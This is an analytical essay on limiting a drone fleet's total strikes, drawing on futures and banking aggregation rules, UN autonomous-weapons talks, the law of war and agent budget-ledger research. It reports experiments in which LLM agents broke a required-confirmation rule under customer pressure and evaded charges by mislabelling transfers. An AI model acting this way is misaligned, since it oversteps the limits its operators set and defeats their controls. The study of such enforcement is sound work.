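The Commodity Futures Trading Commission limits how many contracts a trader may hold in certain commodities, to keep anyone from cornering a market. Traders could evade a per-account limit by opening more accounts, so the Commission's aggregation rule, 17 CFR 150.4, counts some accounts together. A person who controls the trading in several accounts, or owns 10 percent or more of each, generally has to add up their positions. People who act under an "expressed or implied agreement or understanding" count as a single person. Anyone who controls several accounts with substantially identical trading strategies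 must add up the positions in those accounts even where an exemption would otherwise apply.

The courts have tested the idea of an implied agreement. In 1977 the Commission sued seven members of the Hunt family of Texas and a family company over their soybean futures. The limit was 3 million bushels per trader, so eight separate traders could hold up to 24 million. Together the Hunts held more than 20 million. In 1979 a federal appeals court upheld the finding that they had acted together. No one had produced a written agreement, so the judges relied on circumstantial evidence, including the relatives' parallel trades.

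Each of the three grounds has a military counterpart. Common control corresponds to a common commander. Substantially identical strategies resemble copies of one program, though the rule covers them only when one person controls the accounts. An implied agreement is the closest match for the artillery and drone planners, but it is also the hardest ground to apply because it requires an understanding between people. Two optimisers that have adjusted to each other may produce the same parallel pattern without any such understanding.

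The exemptions may be more useful than the rule. An owner and a company it partly owns can keep separate limits if they trade independently, which requires separately developed trading systems and written procedures that keep each from learning about the other's trades. An army could borrow that standard and presume that two planners share one limit unless their commanders show that the planners work independently. Few planners in one theatre would pass, because armies share target data, partly to keep their units from shooting at each other.

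Position limits work in futures markets because trading leaves a nearly complete record. Brokers and exchanges report large positions, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission can demand to know who stands behind an account. Jamming leaves gaps in a record of drone actions just when the record is needed. A trader who goes over the limit can also sell the excess the next morning, and the courts can take years to settle whether there was a breach, as they did in the Hunt case. A strike cannot be undone, so a military limit would have to block it beforehand, on worse information than a futures regulator has afterwards.

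The other rule covers cash transactions of more than $10,000, which American banks have long had to report. A customer could try to avoid this by splitting a deposit. Under 31 CFR 1010.313, a bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and that they total more than $10,000, either paid in or taken out, in one business day. All of a bank's domestic branches count as one institution, so if it knows that a customer deposited $4,000 at each of three branches on the same day, it must count them as one deposit of $12,000.

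That rule needs a way to identify the customer, a time window and a central record for all branches. Each leaves gaps. Deposits of $6,000 at two banks lead to no report from either, and deposits of $6,000 on Monday and Tuesday aren't added together. The law partly covers this by making it a crime to split transactions to avoid the report. The threat of prison may deter a customer, but it can't deter planning software that divides a strike among platforms because that plan scores higher.

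The cash rule's knowledge requirement is the part that fits war least well. A bank has to add two deposits together only if it knows they belong together. If a fleet limit likewise covered only strikes reported over the fleet's network, every broken link would loosen it, because a drone that received no reports would leave the other drones' strikes out of its count. A fleet limit should instead count strikes that might have happened until somebody shows that they didn't. The cash rule also lets the bank accept the deposits once it has added them up, as long as it files a report, so it is a better model for when a fleet must notify its commander than for when it must stop.

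### The unit in the UN text

Neither rule would have helped if its drafters had not specified the unit it applied to. The December 2025 draft from the UN expert group, the GGE on LAWS, does not specify the unit, so its limit on "the number of engagements" could apply to each weapon or to a whole operation.

The context favours a count for each operation. The phrase ends a list of what makes up "the scale of the operation", after the types of targets, the duration and the geographical scope, and nobody would set a geographical scope for each munition. But the words that follow are about what the weapon systems can undertake, so a manufacturer could reasonably read them as a setting for each system. The draft doesn't define "operation" or "engagement". A commander could therefore split an operation in two, as with the mission orders above, and five drones attacking one tank could count as one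 engagement or five.

Even a limit on each system might cover a whole group. The draft describes an autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons" and other components. On that description, eight drones that share data and assign targets among themselves could be one system with one limit. The ten unconnected drones near Bakhmut would be ten systems. Jamming could then increase the total allowed. If the limit is 25 units per system and jamming splits the eight drones into groups of three and five, they become two systems. The caps allow the first group 15 units and the second 25, for a total of 40 instead of 25. According to a United Nations transcript, delegates later discussed whether components that "operate together" might be a simpler phrase, but drones that have lost contact don't obviously operate together either.

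The December wording was not final. After the June revision, UNODA lists a final report, which the group adopted by consensus on 4 September. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine transcript of the 3 September session, the chair goes through the measures for human control in order. The engagement count had been replaced by a measure that was, in the chair's words, "in essence, in line with the language of the 2023 report", with some clarification added. The group's 2023 report had asked for limits on the duration, geographical scope and scale of an operation, but not for a count of engagements. The count may have been dropped, or it may be the clarification, so the December wording is no basis for claiming that states have agreed to limit the number of engagements, let alone to set a limit for each operation.

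On the last day, the chair also put on record how the group understood its description of these weapons, according to a United Nations transcript. The description covers a system that picks its own targets from a category, such as tanks. A "specific group of targets", by contrast, is one that the people planning the attack have chosen themselves, such as a particular formation. The chair's explanation implies that a system restricted to such a group may fall outside the description. If so, strikes by 100 drones on a convoy their commander has picked out might not count toward a limit on autonomous engagements, however many times they strike it.

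### What the Review Conference decided

The report then went to the Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which the experts had met. By March, more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), judged that the final report understated the group's progress but was a sufficient basis for starting negotiations. Türkiye, however, joined the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations.

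The conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a commitment to binding rules. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed negotiations. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that states instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

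Russia and the United States were the main opponents. Le Poidevin (2026), in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*, had reported on the opening day that both looked set to resist negotiations on binding rules. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" on the last night, and by half past three in the morning the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" had also been removed. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and the bargaining took place behind closed doors, so the account of who objected to which word comes from one side. It fits both governments' positions earlier in the year. Russia argued at a September preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own methods of human control,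 according to a transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). Varella reports that in March the United States had refused the term "human control" and offered "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

No treaty currently limits how many engagements a fleet may carry out or defines which platforms make up a fleet. A government that wants such a limit has to decide for itself which platforms to count, and its opponent may decide differently.

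### When the law adds up the harm

Existing law already partly determines what is counted together. The rule of proportionality in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Whether an attack satisfies this rule depends on what counts as one attack.

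When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the military advantage meant the advantage expected from "the attack considered as a whole", not only from isolated parts of it. Germany, Italy and several other states made similar declarations. The statute of the International Criminal Court likewise refers to the "overall" military advantage.

Assessing strikes together can make them easier or harder to justify. Suppose an armoured column can use any of four bridges, and each strike on a bridge is likely to kill one civilian. Destroying one bridge may well be disproportionate, because the column can take another and the strike achieves almost nothing. Destroying all four stops the column, and the whole attack may be lawful. Now suppose five drones are each due to strike the same radar, and each strike is again likely to kill one civilian. The law sets no fixed ratio, but for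 illustration, assume a commander judges that destroying the radar would justify two deaths. Each strike is acceptable when assessed alone, but the five together are likely to kill five civilians, which exceeds the commander's limit.

The British declaration mentions only the advantage, but the harm has to be counted over the same strikes for the comparison to make sense. Otherwise a lawyer could weigh the gain from a whole campaign against the deaths from one munition. According to the Red Cross committee's 1987 commentary on the protocol, a concerted attack in several places has to be judged as a whole, but this doesn't permit individual actions that would cause severe civilian losses. The protocol also classifies a bombardment as indiscriminate if it treats clearly separate military targets in a town as one objective.

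The law is less settled on whether separate lawful attacks can become unlawful when taken together. In the Kupreškić case in 2000, judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia suggested that they might, if an attacker repeatedly struck in the grey area between lawful and unlawful. In the same year, a committee reviewing NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the tribunal's prosecutor argued that lawful attacks do not amount to a crime merely because there are many of them.

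A drone with information only about its own strike can't make any of these judgements. A fleet limit can cap the expected harm of all strikes together, which would have stopped the five drones at the radar from jointly exceeding the cap if they had shared a count. The cap can't establish whether a strike is proportionate, because the military advantage changes too. Once the first drone has destroyed the radar, the next four strikes gain no advantage, even if the fleet is well below its limit.

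### When small attacks become an armed attack

The law on when a state may use force in self-defence raises a similar question about whether incidents should be counted together. The UN Charter permits self-defence if an "armed attack" occurs. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice distinguished armed attacks from lesser uses of force, such as a mere frontier incident, by their scale and effects. The Court also found that it had too little information to decide whether incursions from Nicaragua into Honduras and Costa Rica amounted, "singly or collectively", to an armed attack, wording that left room for counting them together.

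The Court returned to this question in 2003, in the Oil Platforms case between Iran and the United States. American forces had destroyed Iranian oil platforms in the Persian Gulf in October 1987, after a missile hit a tanker flying the American flag, and again in April 1988, after a mine damaged the frigate Samuel B. Roberts. The United States pleaded self-defence and, for the first operation, cited a series of earlier incidents as well as the missile. The Court held that "even taken cumulatively" those incidents did not seem to be an armed attack on the United States, and it left open whether Iran was responsible for them. It did not rule out that the mining of a single warship could be enough.

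The Court has twice allowed that small attacks might together amount to an armed attack, but it did not find that they did in either case. Its rulings therefore don't give commanders a number of small attacks that is sure to stay below the threshold. The United States has also long rejected the idea that force must reach a certain gravity before a state may defend itself, so an opponent may not apply the Court's threshold.

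The Court's counting differs from a typical fleet limit in two ways. First, the Court set no time window. A fleet limited to 25 strikes a night can carry out 250 in ten nights without exceeding its limit. Second, the Court added up the actions it could attribute to a state. These include the actions of all the state's armed forces, however many commanders they have, but may not include those of allied fighters. In the Nicaragua case, the Court declined to attribute everything the contra rebels did to the United States, which had paid and equipped them, because the evidence did not show that it had "effective control" of the particular operations. A government could keep its own fleet within a limit while supplying drones to a militia that has no limit. A court might count their strikes separately, but the state under attack would have little reason to.

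The Court applied the same logic to the response. The American attack on the oil platforms in April 1988 was part of Operation Praying Mantis, in which American forces also destroyed two Iranian frigates and other vessels and aircraft. The United States wanted the Court to weigh the strike on the platforms as a response to one mine. The Court instead considered the scale of the whole operation.

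## Checking every action against one shared account

Once a commander has decided which platforms and actions to count, the most direct way to enforce a limit on the total is to keep one shared account for the fleet, which is the central ledger Heng recommends. Each drone checks the account before it strikes, and doesn't strike if that would take the total over the limit. This requires a working link between every drone and the account, so this section assumes for now that nobody is jamming.

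As Heng's example showed, reading a correct balance isn't enough, because two agents can try to use the same units at once. The account therefore has to reserve the unit in the same step as the check, before the drone acts. If the eight drones have used 24 of their 25 units and two of them request one in the same second, the first reservation brings the account to 25 and the second request fails.

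Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, reproduced this race condition with live software agents. Three agents shared a budget of 60 units of money for calls to a language model, and each call cost 23. In one arrangement, each agent checked the budget before its call and recorded the cost afterwards. In all 30 trials, all three agents passed the check before any of them had recorded a cost, and together they spent 69. When agents had to reserve money before calling, none of the 30 trials went over budget. Khan had set the model to behave almost identically each time, so the trials show how the error arises but not how often it would occur elsewhere. Khan's catalogue of budget problems in public agent software includes 11 cases that follow the same pattern.

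Reserving also blocked a call that the budget could have covered. As Ye and Tan (2026) point out in *Agent Contracts*, the cost of a model call is known only afterwards, so the software reserves an estimate and then returns any unused amount. Khan's estimate was 31 per call. Two calls would have cost 46, well within the budget, but two reservations came to 62, so only one agent could run.

### Reserve, confirm, cancel

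*The Irreversibility Budget*, by Bardia Mohammadi and Laurent Bindschaedler of the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, centers on this kind of account for agents that buy goods, delete data or release code. An agent reserves a charge before it acts, confirms the charge afterwards, and cancels the reservation if it doesn't act.

For the eight drones, part of a mission might go like this, with one unit for each strike:

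| Event | Reserved | Spent | Left of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 0 | 22 | 3 |
| Drone 2 reserves 1 unit | 1 | 22 | 2 |
| Drone 5 reserves 2 units for two strikes | 3 | 22 | 0 |
| Drone 7 asks for 1 unit and gets nothing | 3 | 22 | 0 |
| Drone 2 releases its weapon and confirms | 2 | 23 | 0 |
| Drone 5 finds its target already destroyed and cancels | 0 | 23 | 2 |
| Drone 7 asks again and reserves 1 unit | 1 | 23 | 1 |

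Write B for the limit, R for the amount reserved, S for the amount spent and c for the charge of the next action. The account accepts a request only if

R + S + c ≤ B

Confirming moves c from R to S, which leaves their sum unchanged, and cancelling reduces the sum. No sequence of these steps can take R + S above B, provided that no action uses more than its reservation. The agent that could go from 4.9 to 5.9 under Sahoo's rule would be refused here.

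Limits can be nested, so the software also checks every level above the agent. In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's design, these levels are the workflow, which is the job that several agents share, and the owner of all the agents. The software has to check every level and enter the reservation at all of them in one indivisible step. Otherwise, two drones in different groups could both pass the check on the force's account before either reservation appeared there, and together exceed the force's limit.

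The account must also handle ordinary faults. A sender that gets no acknowledgement will usually resend its message, so the same confirmation may arrive twice but must count only once. If the computer holding the account restarts, it must recover the open reservations. Otherwise, it would hand out units that drones were about to use.

A person can still allow an action that the account has refused. In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's design, the approval creates a separate allocation with its own record and leaves the limit unchanged, so anyone reviewing the mission can tell which actions fitted within the limit and which a person allowed beyond it.

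### Who sets the charge

The inequality holds whatever the charges are, so an agent that set its own could declare a charge of zero and never run out of budget. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, trusted software outside the agent sets the charge. The software identifies an action from evidence such as the tool being called and the request's destination address, never from the agent's own label, and later checks that identification against a receipt. An action it can't identify gets the highest charge that might apply.

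American regulators came to a similar view about human traders. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) requires brokers to check customers' orders against financial limits and to control those checks themselves, so that customers don't police their own trading.

Another experiment found the same gap that the TeamBench tests showed between instructing agents and constraining them. In *Concordat*, Sikaroudi (2026) tested software agents that handle airline bookings and must get an explicit "yes" before changing one. When the agents asked, simulated customers told them to stop asking and just do it. Agents that had the rule only in their instructions broke it in 13 of 50 tasks with gpt-4.1 and in 29 of 128 runs with Claude Haiku 5.5. When outside software withheld the booking tools until the customer had said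 yes, there were no violations, but this result was guaranteed because the same test for a "yes" unlocked the tools and scored the results. The experiment was also designed to put pressure on the agents. With cooperative customers, the Haiku agents followed the rule every time.

Outside software can also have bugs. An early version of Sikaroudi's program let an agent transfer a negative amount of its budget to another agent, which increased the sender's budget.

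On an armed drone, the natural place for this check is the computer that releases the weapon. The targeting software could request any number of strikes, but the release computer would look up the charge for each one and wait for a reservation before releasing the weapon. Sahoo has developers build the classification of actions, procurement agencies verify it, and the commander set the size of the budget. The classification is supposed to reflect whether an action can be undone, how much it affects, and how quickly someone would have to reverse it. Sahoo gives example scores for the two ends of the scale but no method for scoring, say, a strike on a bridge.

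### Fifty purchasing agents

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested their account in a simulation of 50 software agents buying supplies for one company. Each agent could spend up to $50,000 per purchase, with a limit on how often it could buy. The company would tolerate $250,000 of losses over 1,000 time steps, which represented a trading day. Purchases were rare for most of the day, but for 50 steps a price alert made every agent 100 times as likely to propose one. The expected number of proposals was about 125 during the alert and 24 in the rest of the day.

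The company can recover part of the price of a purchase by canceling or returning some of what it bought. In the simulation it recovered 75 percent on average. To allow for a bad case, the account charged 52 percent of the price, which the loss would stay below 95 times out of 100. A $10,000 order therefore had an expected loss of $2,500 but a charge of $5,200.

With only the limits on each agent, the fleet went over the company's tolerance in all 300 runs, by an average factor of 2.4, even though every purchase had passed its own checks. With the shared account, the fleet went over in none of the 300 runs, which is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.3 percent. The researchers then changed the size of the fleet and kept the tolerance at $250,000.

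| Agents | Loss with limits on each agent | Loss with the shared account |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | within the tolerance | about 0.48 times the tolerance |
| 50 | 2.4 times the tolerance | about 0.48 times |
| 200 | 9.7 times | about 0.48 times |
| 1,000 | 48 times | about 0.48 times |

The middle column grows almost exactly in proportion to the number of agents, as the n × c arithmetic suggests. A pilot project could mislead, because a company that tried ten agents would have found the individual limits adequate.

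The 0.48 follows from the size of the charges. Each purchase is charged at 52 percent of its value, so a full account, with $250,000 of charges, represents about $481,000 of purchases. Those purchases lose 25 percent on average, or about $120,000, which is 0.48 of the tolerance. The shared account therefore kept the fleet safe partly by leaving about half of the tolerated loss unused.

In another test, an attacker split a $1.5 million transfer into pieces small enough to pass each agent's cap. Under those caps, the whole transfer went through, and total losses came to 3.9 times the tolerance. Under the shared account, $459,000 went through, however finely the attacker divided the money, because two payments of $5,000 are charged the same in total as one of $10,000. A fleet limit that scores strikes by their effect would have the same advantage unless small effects round down to zero. In that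 case, a planner could do any amount of damage through small strikes that add no charge.

### How realistic is the common trigger?

The simulation assumes that one alert prompts all the agents to buy at the same time. To check that assumption, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler examined the recorded runs described earlier, in which agents that met the same planted instruction mostly took the same action. For ordinary customer-service work, they took 165 tasks that agents had attempted at least three times and treated the attempts at each task as a small fleet. They then shuffled the records to break the link between tasks and actions and see how much agreement would appear by chance. The actual agreement was far greater. Only 22 percent of all the agents' tool calls affected the outside world, so a single agent's log would show few such actions.

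Agreement on a task isn't quite the same as a burst, because the benchmark agents didn't run at the same time.

Buying planners from different companies may help less than hoped. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models 64 trading situations and measured how much their decisions still moved together after allowing for the correct response to the price. More capable pairs of models agreed more. Agreement did not differ significantly between pairs from the same company and pairs from different companies, although 21 pairs is a small sample for detecting a difference. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a small benefit from mixing models. Ten forecasting agents running on one model were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. With the level of agreement found between different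 models, ten agents would be worth about 2.2.

Agreement is useful when the shared information is right. In a simulated market, Ross and colleagues found that their agents brought prices closer to the true value than random traders did. When every agent received the same false commentary, pricing errors rose to between five and seven times the baseline. The agents were all language models handling text. Software that recognises vehicles in camera images might agree more or less, and nobody seems to have published an equivalent measurement for a mixed fleet of drones.

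### Stopping before the effect, or after it

A simpler control, called a circuit breaker, would let agents act freely and stop them all when losses reach the limit. In the purchasing simulation, a breaker that registered each loss instantly let losses reach 1.03 times the tolerance, because the purchase that tripped it had already gone through. That overshoot might be acceptable. With a delay of 50 steps, losses reached 2.2 times the tolerance, only slightly below the 2.4 with no breaker. The alert also lasted 50 steps, so the breaker mostly tripped after the buying was over.

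Khan's live tests with software agents produced a similar result on a smaller scale. Two tools that added up costs after each call exceeded the budget in every trial, because they allowed the call that went over the limit and blocked only the next one.

The trading firm Knight Capital provides a real case with much larger sums. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician installing new software in July 2012 missed one of eight servers. The old program left on that server no longer had a working counter to stop it when a customer's order was complete, and on 1 August it turned 212 orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the orders were complete, but the server never received that information.

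Knight's unwanted trades accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing connected that limit to the software that sent the orders. The firm's main monitoring tool relied on someone watching it, and it showed positions only after the trades had happened. It did not show the limits, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight lost more than $460 million and settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

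The SEC rule that Knight violated already required brokers to count each order when it entered the market. While drafting the rule, the SEC rejected a commenter's suggestion to count completed trades instead, because exposure can build up too quickly in an electronic market. The final rule does let brokers count an order at less than its full value if a model predicts that it may never lead to a trade, so long as they keep checking the model.

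Drone strikes take longer to confirm than stock trades. Suppose a fleet releases one weapon every ten seconds and confirms hits after five minutes. By the time it confirms the 25th hit, it has released 30 more weapons. Reserving part of the limit before each release avoids this. Applying the rule's discount to strikes could also let the fleet exceed its limit, because misses may not be independent. If half of all strikes miss, a commander could count each strike as half a unit, so that a limit of 25 hits would permit 50 strikes. On a clear night with the enemy's jammers switched off, nearly all 50 might hit.

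### What the limit costs

With a charge limit equal to the tolerated loss, the account in *The Irreversibility Budget* accepted all the routine purchases made before the alert, but only 14 percent of the purchases agents proposed during it. Once the account was full, everything after that had to wait for the next window, including purchases unrelated to the alert.

The basic procedure accepts requests in the order they arrive, so an unimportant action can take the last unit just before an important one needs it. The design lets the software hold back low-value requests as the account nears its limit, but someone has to rank the requests in advance.

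A larger limit allows more of the burst but is less safe. Runs began to overshoot when the limit exceeded 1.5 times the tolerated loss, and up to 33 percent overshot when it was twice the tolerated loss. A limit of half the tolerated loss still allowed 93 percent of routine work. A tight limit therefore mainly restricts the burst, where a commander is likely to object most.

Some of the lost work can be recovered. When a human authority could approve up to 50 extra purchases per window, 93 percent of the work after the alert went ahead, and the recorded exceptions added $75,000 of exposure. In another test, a runaway workflow reduced a properly functioning one to 48 percent of its normal output. Limiting each workflow to 60 percent of the total raised that to 89 percent. However, because each renewal of the limit made room for more purchases, 72 percent of a simulated purchasing campaign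 got through when it was spread over three windows.

### When the charges are wrong

All these results depend on charges that reflect the real losses. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested charges that didn't, and found that the charges were the weakest part of the design.

When every charge was half the correct amount, 32 percent of runs overshot. This is close to the 33 percent for a doubled limit, as expected, since halving the charges and doubling the limit allow the same purchases. The account gave no warning because its recorded total never exceeded the limit. When charges were four times too high, only 5 percent of the proposed spending went ahead. An operator would at least notice that something was wrong, so the researchers recommend erring on the high side.

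Estimates that err on the high side can far exceed the true cost. In Khan's live tests, the default estimator reserved on average 6.2 times what calls cost, although the median was 2.5 times. A more exact method came close to the true cost but took one to two seconds per call.

Mislabelling did more damage than a general undercharge. In a mix of refundable and final payments, cooperating agents passed off final transfers as refundable ones, which have a lower charge. About $1 million got through, and 77 percent of runs overshot. The trusted registry is meant to prevent this, but its reliability depends on the people who write and audit it. An account that used accurate labels allowed 1.8 times as much spending as one that charged every purchase at face value, with the same safety. The advantage fell to 1.2 times when the types of purchase were nearly alike.

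The hardest error to fix arose when the alert affected the loss on each purchase as well as the number of purchases. If every buyer tries to return the same goods on the same day, they will all recover less. The researchers lowered the average recovery during the alert from 75 percent to 25 percent. An average purchase then lost 75 percent of its price but was charged at only 52 percent, and 59 percent of runs overshot. Raising the charges when an alert begins would help, but only if the software notices the alert almost at once. With a delay of five steps, 39 percent of runs still overshot, and a delay of ten steps was no better than never noticing. Agents were making about 2.5 proposals per step, so by then the account had little room left.

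Strikes can combine in the same way. A low charge to the account looks reasonable for destroying any one of the four bridges in the earlier example, but four low charges would understate the effect of destroying them all, even if an analyst had worked out each one carefully. A better account would raise the charge for the second bridge once the first was destroyed, and again for the third. This requires someone to know in advance which targets can substitute for each other.

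Armies already make an estimate that could serve as a charge. Before a strike, American planners follow a classified manual to estimate the likely harm to civilians and recommend ways to reduce it. Defense Daily, a trade publication, quotes an assessment that recalibrating this process could correct any systematic underestimates of casualties. If the estimates are too low, a fleet limit based on them would have the same fault as the account with half charges, and would give just as little warning. The estimates also leave out how the enemy's government will react.

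### From purchases to strikes

This design's central inequality applies to strikes as well as to dollars. The reason for reserving before acting also applies to both, and it is stronger for weapons because a drone can cancel a strike only before it releases its weapon.

The advice to set charges too high carries over much less well because it assumes that a refusal does little harm. A company that misses a purchase pays more later, but an air-defence unit that can't fire may let a missile through. A launcher whose account is full protects people no better than an empty one, so Ukraine's shortage of interceptors in the summer of 2026 gives an idea of the harm, although no software limit caused it. Russia launched 195 ballistic missiles at Ukraine in July and Ukraine shot down 29 of them, according to Ukrainian defence ministry figures in Guancha's *Only 1 of 27 Intercepted* (2026), a Chinese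 news report. On 5 August it shot down none of 24. Novikov (2026), in *Why Russia's ballistic missiles are increasingly getting through Ukrainian defenses*, reports at least 17 deaths in that barrage.

Asking a human to approve an exception won't always solve this. Novikov writes that air-defence crews have minutes, and sometimes only seconds, to find and intercept a ballistic missile. A commander could exempt these interceptions from the fleet limit or give them a large separate limit. That seems right for missiles falling on a city, but a Patriot battery, also a defensive system, shot down a British jet in 2003, and an exemption would have covered that mistake. An exemption restricted to objects on a ballistic path would be safer than one for everything an operator calls defence.

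Reservations are also harder to manage when the agent can disappear. If a purchasing agent crashes before it confirms an order, the company can ask the supplier whether the order went through. If a drone reserves one unit and then vanishes, it may have struck, or the enemy may have shot it down first. *The Irreversibility Budget* lets old reservations expire when the account is nearly full. Letting a drone's reservation expire would be unsafe unless the drone is sure to hold fire after the same deadline. The unit should stay reserved until someone knows whether the drone struck.

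Nobody has tried this account on a drone, even in simulation. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler didn't simulate cancellations or refunds, which probably made the limit look more restrictive than it would be. Their safety results probably look better than they would in practice, because the researchers constructed the prices themselves instead of having to learn them.

They also measured the speed of the account, separately from the purchasing simulation. Reserving and confirming a charge across all three levels took 2.6 millionths of a second on one computer that saved nothing to disk. A fleet's account would have to survive the loss of the machine that holds it, so it would need copies on other machines, and those copies would have to agree by radio before a drone could fire. They did not test what happens when some of the machines can't reach the others.

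## What agreement across a fleet requires, and how jamming breaks it

In the purchasing simulation, a circuit breaker with a 50-step delay mostly tripped after the buying was over. A fleet that counts its strikes by radio has the same problem, because every report takes time to arrive.

### Counts that arrive late

If n platforms each act r times a second and a report takes d seconds to arrive, the count is missing about

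n × r × d

actions at any moment. For 100 drones that each fire once every 30 seconds, with reports that take 10 seconds, that is 100 × 1/30 × 10, or about 33. If the fleet limit is 40, the fleet reaches it when the commander's display still shows about 7.

An order to stop also takes time. If it needs s seconds to reach the drones, the commander has to send it when the displayed count reaches

B − n × r × (d + s)

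where B is the fleet limit. With 10 seconds in each direction, the 100 drones fire about 67 times in those 20 seconds, which is more than the whole limit of 40. The commander would have to order them to stop before they had started. Eight drones firing at the same rate need a margin of only about 5, so a commander with a limit of 25 could wait until the display showed 19.

That margin covers the average case. A guarantee has to allow for each drone firing as fast as it can. If a drone's own computer enforces a gap of at least 30 seconds between strikes, the drone can strike at most once in any 20-second period. The guaranteed margin is then one unit per drone, so the commander of the eight drones has to stop them at 17. This margin is also realistic after a common trigger, because all the drones may fire within the same few seconds.

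Working radios usually deliver messages in much less than 10 seconds. *Designing, Deployment and Field Testing of C2Stack for Networked Intelligent Software-Defined UAVs* (McManus, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports measured delays inside a drone radio system totaling about 8 milliseconds for a direct link and 6 more for each relay. But the drones broadcast their status only every 0.75 to 1.5 seconds, so a count based on those broadcasts could be more than a second old however fast the radio is.

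Results from outdoor flights are worse. In *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026) flew eight small drones, each of which broadcast where it might be during the next four seconds so that the others could avoid it. In one flight, messages took 0.3 to 0.6 seconds to arrive on average. In a later phase, the slowest took 2.8 seconds, and each drone received on average about 60 percent of the messages it should have. If 100 drones each fired every 30 seconds, delays like these would typically leave one or two strikes missing from the count, and about nine at worst.

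A missing report can do more harm than a slow one. If drone 4 transmits "one more strike" and the message never arrives, the count stays wrong. If drone 4 instead sends its running total in every message, the next one to arrive corrects the error. At 40 percent loss, five messages in a row would all fail about 1 percent of the time if losses were independent, but jamming causes long runs of losses.

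A dropped link is worse. In ground measurements for *Multi-Connectivity for UAVs* (2026), a mesh radio had a round trip of about 5 milliseconds and took a few seconds to reconnect, while a satellite link had a round trip of up to 200 milliseconds and took a few minutes. In three minutes, the 100 drones could fire 600 times.

### Watching a total with few messages

More frequent reports keep the count more current but also crowd the radio channel. Phillips and colleagues calculated that each drone's computer could process messages from 3,968 drones every half-second cycle, but they expect the radio network to fail with far fewer drones.

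The coordinator doesn't need a report of every strike while the total is far below the limit. *Algorithms for Distributed Functional Monitoring* (Cormode, Muthukrishnan and Yi, 2008) uses this to design a method for battery-powered sensors, which use most of their energy on radio. *Continuous Distributed Monitoring* (Cormode, 2012) gives a version for an exact count.

The method works in rounds. With k drones and a threshold of τ strikes, each drone in round j sends a report whenever it has τ/(2ʲ × k) unreported strikes. When the coordinator has received k reports, it announces the next round, which halves the number of strikes between reports. After the round in which that number reaches one, the drones report each remaining strike individually.

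With eight drones and a threshold of 128, the rounds go like this:

| Round | Strikes between a drone's reports | Total reported at the end of the round | Highest possible actual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 64 | 113 |
| 2 | 4 | 96 | 117 |
| 3 | 2 | 112 | 119 |
| 4 | 1 | 120 | 120 |
| Final count | 1 | 128 | 128 |

The highest possible total at the end of round 1 is 113, because seven drones may each have 7 unreported strikes, while the drone whose report ended the round has none. The drones send eight reports in each of the four rounds and eight more at the end, 40 in total instead of 128. The coordinator also makes four announcements. Doubling the threshold to 256 adds only one round of eight reports, because the number of messages grows in proportion to k log(τ/k).

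Drones have to report more often as the fleet nears its strike limit, because their unreported strikes add up. With 64 strikes left, each of the eight drones can safely leave 7 strikes unreported, since 8 × 7 is 56. With 8 left, one unreported strike per drone would use up all of them.

If a warning anywhere between 112 and 128 strikes is good enough, the coordinator can give it after round 3, when the drones have sent only 24 reports. In general, the amount of communication then depends on the number of drones and the relative width of that range, but not on the threshold. Cormode and colleagues also prove that no deterministic method can work with much less.

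The method would not help the eight drones with a limit of 25, because even in the first round each drone would have to report after fewer than two strikes. It suits larger totals, such as a damage score in the thousands. It also assumes that reports arrive instantly, so a commander still has to subtract the margin for late counts. The method only detects that the fleet has reached the threshold, so a separate mechanism has to stop the next strike.

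Random reporting can save more messages. In a 2012 method by Huang, Yi and Zhang, each site reports an event only with a certain probability, and the coordinator estimates the rest. With k sites, this reduces the number of messages needed for a running estimate from the order of k to the order of √k, which could mean up to ten times fewer for 100 drones. Cohen, Shechner and Stemmer (2025) found an attack on this method in *A Simple and Robust Protocol for Distributed Counting*. An attacker who can observe the estimate sends events to one site until the estimate changes, then moves on to the next. Each site therefore stops receiving events just after it reports, when the coordinator's estimate for it is too high, and these errors add up. An enemy that could observe the fleet's count might use decoys in the same way to make the fleet stop early.

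Cohen and colleagues also give a simple replacement that resists the attack, because its estimate doesn't depend on which site received an event. The estimate can still be wrong by chance, so fixed reporting intervals are better for a limit the fleet must never exceed.

### Keeping one exact record

To prevent overshoot entirely, each drone has to reserve a unit in the shared account before it strikes, and the drones' copies of that account have to agree. Consensus procedures let separate machines settle on one record despite delays and failures. One of the best known is Raft, which Diego Ongaro and John Ousterhout published in 2014.

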